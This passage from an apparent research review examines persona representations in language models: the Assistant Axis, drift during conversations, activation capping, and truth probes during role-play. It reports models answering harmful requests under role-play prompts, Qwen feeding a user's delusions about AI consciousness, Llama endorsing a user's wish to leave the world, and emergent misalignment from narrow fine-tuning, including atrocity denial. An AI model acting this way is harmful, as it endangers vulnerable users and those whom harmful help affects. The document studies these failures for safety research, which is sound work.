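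Yoo and colleagues found a similar effect with a well-known prompt that casts the model as an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli. Across nine languages, Qwen gave clear help with harmful requests 51.1% of the time without steering, 22.9% when steered strongly towards the Assistant and 57.7% when steered away from it.

The direction therefore affects the substance of replies as well as the name the model gives itself. But a harmless reply does not always mean that the model has recognised a harmful request. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen plays the head of a human-trafficking network and is asked how it identifies suitable targets. Steered towards the Assistant, it recommends checking references and assessing candidates for their fit with company culture, and it also mentions finding people who may be vulnerable. The reply no longer sounds like the villain, but it reads like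 advice on ordinary hiring. If the Assistant had broken character because it disagreed with the villain, it would presumably have said something about trafficking.

### The axis before post-training

If post-training created the Assistant, it might have created the axis too. To investigate this, Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. Base models only continue text, so the researchers supplied openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions of each opening at every steering strength.

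Steering towards the Assistant made the speakers in these completions more likely to have supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to have a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Only Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and only Llama's became less creative and curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly derives from helpful human characters the model learned in pre-training, and that it gained other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. Beckmann and Butlin read the result the same way, and this reading fits the persona selection model. But the steering shows only that the direction already had a related effect in the base model, not that it was important there.

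Lu and colleagues also tested the direction's importance. They ran the role-play responses that the instruction-tuned Gemma had written through base Gemma and repeated the principal component analysis on the resulting activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals, and the default Assistant again lay towards one end of the first component. The role vectors had similarities above 0.99, but averages over this much text tend to be similar anyway, so the components are the better comparison. Anthropic reports in its summary that the axes of base and post-trained models "looked very similar". The extraction evidence comes from this one base model, processing text that its post-trained counterpart had written.

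Base Gemma reproduced most of the map while processing someone else's words. It was not playing the accountant or the ghost, and it had no Assistant persona to depart from. A network can apparently place a passage along something like the Assistant Axis by recognising what kind of speaker would write it. A rise in the projection inside the duke's bracketed aside could therefore reflect the same recognition, without the Assistant having returned.

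### How much of the axis is wording?

The way Lu and colleagues built the axis gives another reason for caution. Their judge labelled replies partly by whether they mentioned being an AI. If the duke's reply contained an aside in which the model spoke as an AI, the judge should have labelled it "somewhat role-playing", and it would not have counted towards the fully played duke. Lu and colleagues did not filter the default answers this way, and some of them presumably contained phrases such as "as an AI", especially in response to questions about feelings. Some of the axis's length may therefore come from the phrases themselves.

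The labels could also have influenced the principal component analysis. There were only 275 roles, but the analysis yielded 448 components in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and 377 in Llama, which implies that it included many partly played roles. More than 170 roles in Gemma, more than 180 in Qwen and about 100 in Llama must have supplied both a fully played and a partly played vector. Part of the spread along the first component might therefore come from whether the model mentions being an AI while playing a role such as an accountant.

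The vocabulary that the axis promotes gives some indication of how large this effect is. Yoo and colleagues examined this vocabulary with the word-ranking tool that Anthropic had used to find "disclaimer" and "fictional" at the start of a role-played reply. For the English axis in Qwen, the top words on the Assistant side included "recommendations", "assistance" and "additional". The top words on the role-playing side were Chinese words for "eternal", "forever", "tiny" and "astonishing". For the Tamil axis, the role-playing side included the Chinese words for "fantasy", "dreamscape" and "myth".

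None of the leading English words refers to being an AI, so the axis is probably not just a detector of the phrase "as an AI". But the contrast between "recommendations" and "eternity" is largely one of register. In most of the 31 languages tested, the Assistant side also aligned with a sparse autoencoder feature automatically labeled as explanatory, encyclopedic phrasing, and the role-playing side with one labeled as vivid, lyrical language. It therefore remains a serious possibility that the axis measures the difference between advice and literature.

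Translation is a partial check because it changes nearly every word. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis in each of the 31 languages and compared it with the English one. The similarity ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Sampling noise does not seem to explain the Swahili figure, since two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886. Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one.

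The Spanish result shows that the axis does not depend on particular English words. It could still depend on register, which a good translation preserves. The Swahili result suggests that Qwen has a family of related Assistant directions instead of a single one. Even Chinese, the main language of Qwen's developer, reached only 0.621, although the default Assistant and the played roles were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. A researcher who used the English axis to measure an aside in Swahili could miss much of the change.

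Yoo and colleagues also rebuilt the axes without the judge's filter, averaging all the responses for each role. The filter had kept 82.4% of responses in languages with a lot of web text but only 37.9% in those with little. Removing it left the relationship between web text and similarity to English unchanged, with a correlation of 0.774 either way, so the filter does not explain the differences between languages. This comparison does not measure how far each axis moved when the partly played responses were added back, which would settle how much the labels matter.

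Danilov and colleagues built a similar direction in Gemma-3-4B-IT without using a judge. They gave the model 40 neutral prompts, once with no system prompt and once with an instruction to be one of four personas, and subtracted one mean activation from the other. They then steered the model with individual sparse autoencoder features and measured how far its activations moved along this direction.

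Eleven features that made text more literary also affected who seemed to be speaking. Suppressing them moved the activations towards the Assistant, and the model began to comment on the story or gave its characters the Assistant's manner. Amplifying them moved the activations away from the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues corrected for the movement that random features with the same geometric overlap would have caused. An axis of this kind evidently does not need a judge's labels. But literary style and immersion in a character were so closely linked in this model that changing one changed the other, which makes it harder to separate the speaker from the style.

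Removing the judge doesn't solve the wording problem, because the replies in the two conditions still use different words. Only a test like the duke's insincere bracket, in which the speaker changes but the wording stays the same, could solve it. Lu and colleagues also warn that the Assistant may not correspond to a linear direction at all, and that the weights may encode some aspects of it that never appear explicitly in the activations. So even if the projections matched in such a test, the two speakers could still differ elsewhere.

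### Half in character

The "somewhat role-playing" responses, which combine the role with an acknowledgment of being an AI, are the closest thing in this study to a model that is partly out of character. In a typical example, Gemma played a psychologist and was asked for its name. It offered "Dr. Lex" and explained that as an AI it did not have a real name. As a judge, it introduced itself as Judge LawBot, an AI designed to emulate a judge.

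If the axis measures what its name suggests, the vectors for these responses should lie between those for fully played roles and the default Assistant. The steering experiment supports this indirectly, since Gemma and Qwen tended to mix role and disclaimer in the 50 roles nearest the Assistant, and steering away from the Assistant removed the disclaimer. However, roles such as accountant and debugger may be near the Assistant simply because they write like it, whether or not they mention being an AI.

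Even a vector exactly in the middle would be ambiguous, because a role vector averages over whole responses. Suppose the duke's reply has 80 tokens of monologue with a projection of 1 and a 20-token aside with a projection of 6. The average is (80 × 1 + 20 × 6) / 100 = 2. A reply in which the model played the duke half-heartedly throughout, with a projection of 2 at every token, would have the same average. Someone studying asides therefore couldn't use the average to tell whether the model switched between speakers or blended them. That would require projections for individual tokens, grouped by whether they belong to the monologue or the aside.

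Danilov and colleagues came closer to finding what switches a model out of character. At an early layer of Gemma, they found four features that, when amplified, made the model stop playing a persona and talk about the performance. One led it to describe what portraying the character would feel like, and another led it to explain how someone should play the character or write the story. Three of the four still worked after the persona had already given a reply, so they did more than keep the model from starting the role. But the effect appeared only when the steering covered at least part of a later user message, so in Gemma the move into commentary seems to depend on how the model processes the user's request. The duke's aside comes mid-reply, without a new user message, so it may arise through a different mechanism.

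## What moves a model along the Assistant direction during a conversation?

The Assistant Axis runs from the average played role to the default Assistant, so researchers can track a model's position during a conversation by projecting each reply onto it. Persona drift is movement away from the Assistant's usual region as the conversation goes on. Earlier research used the term for a model losing a character assigned by its system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts that Li and colleagues found significant drift of this kind in 2024, within eight rounds of LLaMA-2-70B chatting with itself. Li and colleagues attributed the drift to the model's declining attention to the system prompt. Lu and colleagues extended the idea to the Assistant, which a model can drift away from even when no prompt assigns a role.

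### Drift in four kinds of conversation

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had one language model play the user while the model under study replied without a system prompt. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each of these four domains, the researchers wrote five user profiles, such as a perfectionist graduate student who writes late at night when no therapist is available, and a language model generated 20 topics per profile. This gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The researchers repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the simulated user.

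Coding conversations kept all three models near the Assistant, and writing conversations mostly did too. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the models moved much further away, whichever simulated user they talked to. Llama drifted most in philosophy. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

The simulated users may have produced more drift than real ones would. They were told that the purpose of the exercise was "evoking interesting persona behavior" and that they should keep messages to two sentences and skip the pleasantries. People checked the transcripts for naturalness, but the experiment cannot show how often drift occurs in ordinary use. Some of the difference between domains may also not be drift. When Lu and colleagues used the first principal component in place of the axis, some therapy and philosophy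 conversations were already low at the first reply, before any drift could have occurred.

Coding may also be less stable than these results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They copied a session at a chosen point and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, so the question could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

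Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one long session and scored how closely their answers kept to the usual Assistant manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. Seventeen models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. These scores describe only the text, so the models' activations may not have moved along the axis. The change was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily with the length of the session. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, and one short exchange demonstrating the intended kind of answer restored the usual manner in nearly every model measured. The models therefore seem more likely to be taking their register from the surrounding text than gradually losing the Assistant character.

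### The latest message and the conversation behind it

Lu and colleagues then tried to predict a model's position from the user's latest message alone. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and fitted two regressions to them. One predicted the position of the reply that followed, and the other predicted how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that a regression explains, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

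The latest message predicted a model's position along the Assistant direction well, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77 across the three models, but barely predicted the change in position, with an R² of 0.10.

Lu and colleagues' results fit much better with each message setting the model's position along the Assistant direction afresh than with each message nudging it from its previous position. When a message sets the position afresh, its content determines where the model ends up, but the size of the change also depends on where the model was before. For example, suppose a coding question puts the model at 5 and an emotional confession puts it at 2. A coding question would then produce a change of 3 after a confession and no change after another coding question. If messages only nudged the model, their content should predict the size of the change.

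This favours the current-role account of asides, in which the kind of speaker called for can change from one message to the next. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* found something similar with a different set of directions. In Gemma 2 27B, the conversation topic explained 53–64% of the variation along directions for character traits when the simulated user had no particular personality. When the user did have one, such as ironic or diplomatic, the model mirrored it without being told to. However, the wording account also predicts these results, because a message influences the subject and style of the reply too.

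The regression does not rule out even a lasting state. A therapy conversation might move the model to a position of 2 and hold it there, whatever the user asks next. Nearly every message in that conversation is about the user's feelings, so the embedding would still predict a position of 2. The changes in position between turns would be small and random, so no message could predict them. The R² values would then show the same pattern, even though the conversation as a whole controlled the position and each message was only a clue to which conversation it came from. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on its context. Separating the two explanations would require a test such as putting a coding question in the middle of a therapy conversation, but the simulated users had instructions to stay close to their assigned topic.

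In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and the projection onto the Assistant direction started far from the Assistant's range. It fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough practical questions, it reached the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused half the time when asked to help with a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. The instruction to play the broker was in the context throughout, so later messages can outweigh a role prompt. The effect seems to depend on more than the latest message, since one practical question was not enough to bring the projection into the Assistant's range.

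Other evidence also suggests that earlier turns matter. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how far a model's activations rotate when its behaviour changes between turns, for example from sycophantic to not sycophantic. The rotation was usually smaller than the angle that normally separates the two states, which suggests that the model had not completely left the earlier one.

Danilov and colleagues found that the effect of earlier turns differs between models. They studied "Immersive Simulation Mode", their name for a pattern of features that is active during role-play and stories but almost absent from ordinary Assistant replies. They ran ten-turn conversations from 12 emotional and 12 neutral openings, with another model playing the user. After emotional openings, the feature they tracked in Gemma-3-4B became active immediately and averaged 72% of its usual role-play level. The corresponding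 feature in Llama-3.1-8B started at zero and reached the role-play level by the fourth turn. Both features stayed negligible after neutral openings.

Gemma's jump fits the view that the latest message determines the model's position. Llama's climb does not, because the opening message was already emotional and had no effect on the feature. The growing transcript must have contributed, although the simulated user may also have become more intense. This kind of build-up still gives little support to the lasting-stance account, under which the model's own view of the duke would persist while it writes his lines. Llama instead carried over a tendency towards immersive, theatrical speech.

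### Leaving a fiction without returning to the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also grouped the user messages by meaning and compared the groups that led to the highest and lowest projections. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the model near the Assistant. Users moved it away when they disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked for a specific authorial voice, demanded descriptions of the model's experience, or pushed it to reflect on its own workings. One user asked what the air tastes like when the tokens run out, and another complained that the model was "still hedging".

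A user who interrupts the duke's monologue to ask what the model really thinks, and who rejects a cautious answer, is sending the kind of message that moves a model away from the Assistant. The model may then reply out of character, no longer speaking as the duke, and still have a low projection onto the Assistant direction.

Qwen's projection onto the Assistant direction also fell in a conversation that involved no fiction, as a user kept pushing it on AI consciousness. At first, Qwen gave hedged answers about its own awareness. By the time the user mentioned that family members were worried, Qwen was still speaking as itself but no longer sounded like the Assistant, and it told the user that they were "touching the edges of something real".

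The reverse can happen too, since practical questions raised Qwen's projection while it was supposed to be the broker. Who is speaking and where the reply falls on the axis can therefore vary separately:

| Speaker | Higher projection | Lower projection |
|---|---|---|
| A character | Qwen, assigned the broker's role, explains how to research investments | Qwen invents a past for the broker |
| The model as itself | A model helps a user fix some code | Qwen tells a user that they have found a new kind of mind |

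In the original aside, the model offers to make the duke's speech milder. This resembles editing help, so the aside would probably have a high projection onto the Assistant direction. An aside about what voicing the duke's contempt is like would probably have a lower projection, though the model would be equally out of character. An experiment on asides would therefore need to record whether the model or the duke is speaking, separately from the projection. Otherwise, researchers might count a reflective aside as part of the fiction, or count the duke's practical instructions for opening the sluices as a return to the Assistant.

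### Does distance from the Assistant predict harm?

Lu and colleagues next tested whether a model far from the Assistant is more likely to answer a harmful request on the following turn. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and measured the projection of each reply. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

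The first reply's projection onto the Assistant direction correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the second turn at 0.39 to 0.52, which means it accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in that rate. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the character. The demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, although both were at similar distances from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

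The test does not show that a state persists after its cause is gone. The instruction to play the demon was still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so the model could have been responding to it directly. The first-turn projection may only have reflected how un-Assistant-like the assigned role was. A stricter test would compare the ten openings within each role. If the demon's lowest-projecting replies were followed by the most harmful answers, the projection would predict something that the role prompt alone did not. The published correlation pools all the roles, so it cannot distinguish the projection's predictive value from that of the role prompt.

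### Putting a floor under the projection

If drift permits harmful behaviour, preventing it might make a model safer. Lu and colleagues tried this with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection onto the Assistant Axis. While the model runs, the method replaces each activation h at the chosen layers according to this rule:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the projection and τ is the floor. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the axis was (1, 0) and the duke was at (1, 3), so his projection was 1.0. With a floor of 2.5, the minimum of 1.0 − 2.5 and 0 is −1.5. Subtracting −1.5 times the axis adds 1.5 along it, which moves the duke to (2.5, 3). The default Assistant, at (6, 2), is above the floor, so it does not move.

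This differs from ordinary steering, which adds the same amount to every activation. Anthropic says constant steering towards the Assistant could damage a model's abilities, so the researchers wanted a method that acts only when the projection is too low. They found they had to cap several layers at once, and settled on eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

To choose the floor, they tried several percentiles of the projections of 912,000 earlier replies. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and it was close to the average projection of the Assistant's own replies. This floor is strict, because if the Assistant's replies are spread evenly around their average, about half of them would fall below it. In the two-dimensional example, a floor at the Assistant's average would be 6, which would move the therapist, at 5, as well as the duke.

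Capping reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using these same measures, so the results may be somewhat too favourable. When they replayed the conversations from their case studies with capping on, Qwen stopped encouraging the user's delusions. Llama had originally endorsed another user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping its reply treated suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

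Capping seems most likely to damage fiction, but none of the four ability tests measured the quality of a model's fiction. Requests for an authorial voice lower the projection even when the writing is harmless, so the floor would often apply during ordinary creative work. Capped Qwen still played the information broker, but it redirected the user to ethical alternatives or refused to help. That is a good result when a user wants help with real insider trading, but it would be less useful to a novelist writing about a corrupt broker.

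When Danilov and colleagues suppressed Llama's feature for Immersive Simulation Mode, an elven archivist introduced herself as an expert in "information management, classification, and retrieval". Suppressing a feature is a different intervention from capping, but suppressing literary features in Gemma had also moved its activations towards the Assistant. A capped model might therefore write the duke's announcement of the flood in the style of a consultant. Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offer a public demonstration with default and capped versions of Llama side by side, so anyone can ask both for the monologue.

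Capping would also make asides harder to study. If the duke's lines have a projection of 1 and the aside 6, a floor of 2.5 narrows the gap from 5 to 3.5, although the speakers have not changed. The floor also applies whether or not a character is dangerous, so the angel and the demon, which are at similar distances from the Assistant, would receive nearly the same correction.

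## Does playing a character change what a model represents as true?

A projection onto the Assistant Axis depends on topic and style as well as on the speaker, so researchers cannot easily use it to tell whether anything in the model stays constant while it plays a character. Factual claims are easier to work with because their truth does not depend on who states them. If the duke tells his engineers that water runs uphill, researchers can check whether the model's activations still represent the sentence as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this kind of check in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using historical figures such as Charles Darwin, whose mistaken beliefs are fairly well known.

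### Two kinds of falsehood

The researchers classified statements by whether they are true today and whether the persona would have endorsed them. In an online summary, Sturgeon and colleagues illustrate the four classes with Darwin in 1882:

| | Darwin would endorse | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

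The luminiferous aether was a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed filled space and carried light waves.

The main comparison is between the two classes of falsehood. Neither the aether claim nor the claim about the Sun is true, so a measure of present-day truth should treat them alike, whoever the model is playing. If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, the aether claim should move towards "true" and the claim about the Sun should not. If the persona prompt merely shifted every score up or down, both claims would move together. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore subtract one movement from the other and call the result the protection gap:

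gap = Δ(endorsed falsehoods) − Δ(rejected falsehoods)

Here Δ is the change in a class's average score when the model takes on the persona. If endorsed falsehoods fall by 0.5 and rejected ones by 1.5, the gap is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.0. So the gap can be positive even when neither class has moved closer to "true".

The main analysis used 15 personas, of which ten were real people, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon, and five were generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each class for each persona. The two classes of falsehood cover the same subjects, but they are not matched sentence by sentence. Claude was instructed to use superseded theories and common misconceptions for the endorsed falsehoods, and to include some fabricated historical events in the rejected ones. The two sets may therefore differ in more than whether the persona would have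 agreed with them.

### A probe for truth

The measure is a linear probe of a kind developed by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in *The Geometry of Truth*. They trained their probes on short, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. Some of the statements contained the word "not". In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the statements about Spanish words. Steering along the truth direction also changed the models' answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering along the best direction moved the response to false translations 85% of the way to the usual response to true ones.

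Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from this collection. It computes a score from each activation, as a dot product plus a constant, and a positive score means "true". Raw scores vary between models and layers, so for some comparisons the researchers rescaled them:

calibrated score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

Here s is the statement's raw score, and s_false and s_true are the average raw scores of statements known to be false and true. For example, if those averages are −3 and 2, a claim that scores −2.5 has a calibrated score of 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. If the same claim has a calibrated score of 0.3 after training, its lift is 0.2, so it has moved a fifth of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

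The probe was trained on plain sentences, but persona experiments present each sentence in chat format, so Sturgeon and colleagues tested the probe on held-out true and false statements in that format. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where chance is 0.5. The AUC was 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B and 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, but it fell to chance at Llama's layers 24 to 30. Several of the analyses use layer 30 of Llama, so their results deserve less weight than those from layer 56.

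### How far Darwin's beliefs move

The researchers induced the personas in four ways. In the lightest, they told the model who it was in a system prompt. In the second, they put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life into the context without naming the person. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on 300 answers written in character. The most intensive was Open Character Training, which is designed to instil a character by training the model on a written set of principles.

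The system prompt and the fine-tuning both produced convincing characters. When asked for their name, birthplace and era, the Llama personas answered in character 100% of the time with the prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning. With 32 biographical facts, they did so only 50% of the time, and the model often did not adopt the persona of an obscure person at all.

The model's representation of what is true changed much less. At Llama's layer 56, the protection gap in raw scores was 0.46 with biographical facts, 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning. The gap was positive for all 15 personas with each method. On the calibrated scale, fine-tuning raised the endorsed falsehoods by only 0.05, a twentieth of the distance from false to true. In Qwen, the calibrated gaps for the three methods were between 0.03 and 0.09. A model that almost always introduces itself as Darwin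 still represents the existence of the aether as false, though role-play lowers that claim's score slightly less than the score of a falsehood Darwin would have rejected.

Open Character Training had a larger effect, with a lift of 0.12 in Llama. A model that had fully adopted Darwin's view of the world should treat the aether as less false, and should also treat truths he would have rejected, such as continental drift, as less true. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant sign of the second change with prompting, biographical facts or fine-tuning, although for Llama they looked at the unreliable layer 30. The change did appear in both models after Open Character Training, but it was weak in Qwen, where only 10 of the 15 personas showed it when each model was read with its own retrained probe.

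The size of the change after Open Character Training depends heavily on how the researchers measured it. In Llama, the calibrated protection gap was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model and 0.04 with the original probe. It was 0.39 when they kept the original probe's direction but recalculated the averages for true and false statements. All three gaps are positive, so the model probably moved towards the persona's beliefs, but it is hard to say how far.

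### Backing down in character

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a persona would stand by a false belief. They placed the false claim in the model's turn as if the model had written it, a technique called prefilling, and then had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the response defended the claim. The fine-tuned Llama personas defended their era's false claims only 14% of the time. When a later question depended on the claim, they reasoned as if it were true 36% of the time.

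In one example, the fine-tuned Darwin asserts that the aether pervades all of space. When challenged, he replies that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The model withdraws the claim without breaking character, so a model can retreat from something a character has said without using an aside or returning to the Assistant.

This Darwin may also be backing down because the model is playing his character accurately. The system prompt used both to write his training answers and to run the test describes his style as "Modest, hedging on speculation" and states that he will acknowledge uncertainty. A model playing that character faithfully would concede a point of physics even if it had fully adopted his beliefs. Defence rates varied between personas with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and some of that variation may come from how stubborn each character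 was supposed to be.

### Models that fine-tuning has made harmful

For comparison, the researchers needed a model whose falsehoods might reflect a change in what it represents as true. They used emergent misalignment, which occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They mainly used models trained on bad medical advice. After this training, between 6% and 13% of answers to open-ended questions were misaligned in the three models they studied, up from zero.

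They then tested these models on 13 categories of true and false statements, ranging from Holocaust denial to the locations of capital cities. The probe scores rose most for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on insecure computer code, which contains no opinions about history, also raised its probe score for historical denial by 0.23.

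| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Falsehoods tested | Lift towards "true" | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | Beliefs of the persona's era | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | Beliefs of the persona's era | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | Atrocity denial and praise for the lift; all 13 categories for the defence rate | 0.28 | 56% |

Even the largest lift leaves the average claim well short of "true". Sturgeon and colleagues describe a spectrum in which role-play mainly changes what a model says, while emergent misalignment changes more of what it represents. The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference. When they trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace on as many examples as the misaligned model had received, the lift was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model, and the defence rate was 3%, compared with 46%.

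Emergent misalignment also changed the truth direction. In Llama, the probes trained before and after misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.97 for the fine-tuned personas (measured at layer 30). This change could produce a false reading, so the researchers also scored the misaligned model with the original probe. The lift for historical denial was 0.48 with the original probe and 0.29 with the new one. The activations themselves had evidently moved towards what the original model represented as true.

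But the spectrum is less clear than the table suggests. The 0.28 comes from the two categories that moved furthest, and the average over all 13 is about 0.11, roughly the same as for Open Character Training. The defence rates also do not rise with the lifts. Open Character Training produced the higher defence rate with the smaller lift, and the Lovelace model almost never defended claims whose lift was larger still.

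The misaligned models also defended harmless falsehoods at high rates. In Llama, the lift for the category that includes "Paris is the capital city of Germany" was 0.01. In a matched comparison, Llama defended falsehoods 55% of the time and true statements 35% of the time, so these models are not simply refusing to back down. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as evidence of special commitment to the misaligned claims. However, a model playing a character who likes to insist on false things would produce the same pattern, including the defense of harmless falsehoods like the one about Paris.

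### Truth, or what people commonly say?

All of these readings assume that the probe measures truth, but it might instead measure how plausible a statement sounds. Marks and Tegmark tested a simple version of this objection, that the probe only detects likely text. In statements containing "not", likelihood and truth often point in opposite directions. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some data of this sort, so the truth direction represents more than the likelihood of the text.

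However, Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial facts, so they could not separate truth from common belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly concedes that such probes likely capture an overlap between factual truth and widely accepted human beliefs. The difference hardly matters for capital cities, but it matters a great deal for the aether, because educated people in 1882 commonly believed in it. Playing Darwin might make Victorian opinion more relevant, and a probe for common belief would then show a small protection gap even if the model's representation of the physics had not changed.

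The two classes of falsehood had nearly the same average score before the model took on any persona, so the endorsed ones were not simply more plausible from the start. But when the researchers gave Llama biographical facts about the wrong people, the protection gap was still 0.67, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right person and about 0.35 for neutral encyclopaedic facts. On these figures, much of the gap came from a context full of historical biography, which might make old-fashioned beliefs sound more natural whoever is speaking. The figures come from layer 30, though, and in Qwen only facts about the right person produced a positive gap. The plausibility objection is therefore stronger for Llama than for Qwen.

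As another reply, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to tell falsehoods the persona would endorse from those it would reject, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, which is as close to perpendicular as two random directions would be. So the truth probe is not just detecting what the persona would say. It is less clear whether the second probe detects this, because Claude wrote the two classes of falsehoods from different instructions, and a probe could separate superseded theories from invented events without representing Darwin at all.

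Context also affects truth probes. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed related and unrelated sentences before a statement and measured how the probes responded. The probes reacted to relevant information, as they should, but often to irrelevant sentences too. Schouten and colleagues also note that a probe may pick up what is true from someone else's perspective, such as that of a person mentioned in the text. A persona prompt supplies both irrelevant context and another person's perspective. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), true and false statements also became harder to separate as researchers moved the phrasing away from familiar text, even on questions the model answered correctly. This may partly explain why scores for both true and false statements fell when Llama took on a persona.

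A probe trained on city facts may also miss the relevant representation when a model says something false on purpose. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes transferred well between most subjects, including fiction and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies and on lies told in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. Training a probe on every type of statement together largely fixed these failures, so a general truth direction did exist, but a probe trained on one type did not reliably find it. Role-play might resemble either the cases where probes transferred or those where they failed.

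Steering the model along the probe's direction would help settle what the probe measures during role-play. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a good truth probe should generalise to new wording and subjects, and that manipulating its direction should affect judgments of truth without making unrelated words more likely. Sturgeon and colleagues measured activations along this direction while the model played Darwin, but they don't report testing whether steering along it changed Darwin's assertions.

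### Does the model know that it is playing?

Sturgeon and colleagues say that in ordinary role-play, the model is playing "a character it knows it is playing". If the probe measures truth, their results show that modern facts remain readable while the model processes sentences as Darwin. Knowing that it is playing would also require a representation of the performance itself. A model reading a Victorian physics textbook would presumably represent the aether as false too, without playing anyone. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional", which Anthropic's word-ranking tool found at the start of role-played replies, are closer to such a representation than a truth score is.

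The same problem affects the claim that emergent misalignment goes deeper than role-play. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. A model playing the role well would also defend the claim and reason from it. The post suggests that testing harmful beliefs would be slightly better, because a model might refuse to role-play them. The misaligned models' claims about atrocities are harmful, so they are somewhat better evidence of belief than the Darwin's aether example. But training on harmful advice may have removed the models' reluctance to role-play such beliefs.

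It may not make sense to ask what a model believes apart from any persona. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. The model then acted as though it believed the claim only when its system prompt identified it as Qwen3. The experiment tested behaviour and used no probe, but it suggests that a belief can belong to the model's own named persona, much as belief in the aether belongs to a Darwin persona. If so, when the model gives its "own" opinion in an aside, it could be expressing what it has learned that this persona thinks.

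A further problem is that much of what the duke says has no truth value outside the story. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes statements about fictional places and medicines as neither true nor false, and statements about the duke's valley belong in that class. His contempt for the people who live there is not a factual claim, so to detect the model's disagreement with it, researchers would need a probe for what the model favours or rejects.

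If the lasting-stance account is right, that disagreement should be detectable in the model's internal representations while it writes the duke's lines. The closest result so far is that modern facts remained detectable while a model played Darwin, although the researchers measured this on prepared sentences rather than on speeches the model was composing. The current-role account can also explain this result. A model could make the same knowledge of physics available to every character and use it to write both Darwin's errors and the Assistant's corrections, without representing any opinion of Darwin while writing his lines.

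## Do a model's representations switch when its role switches?

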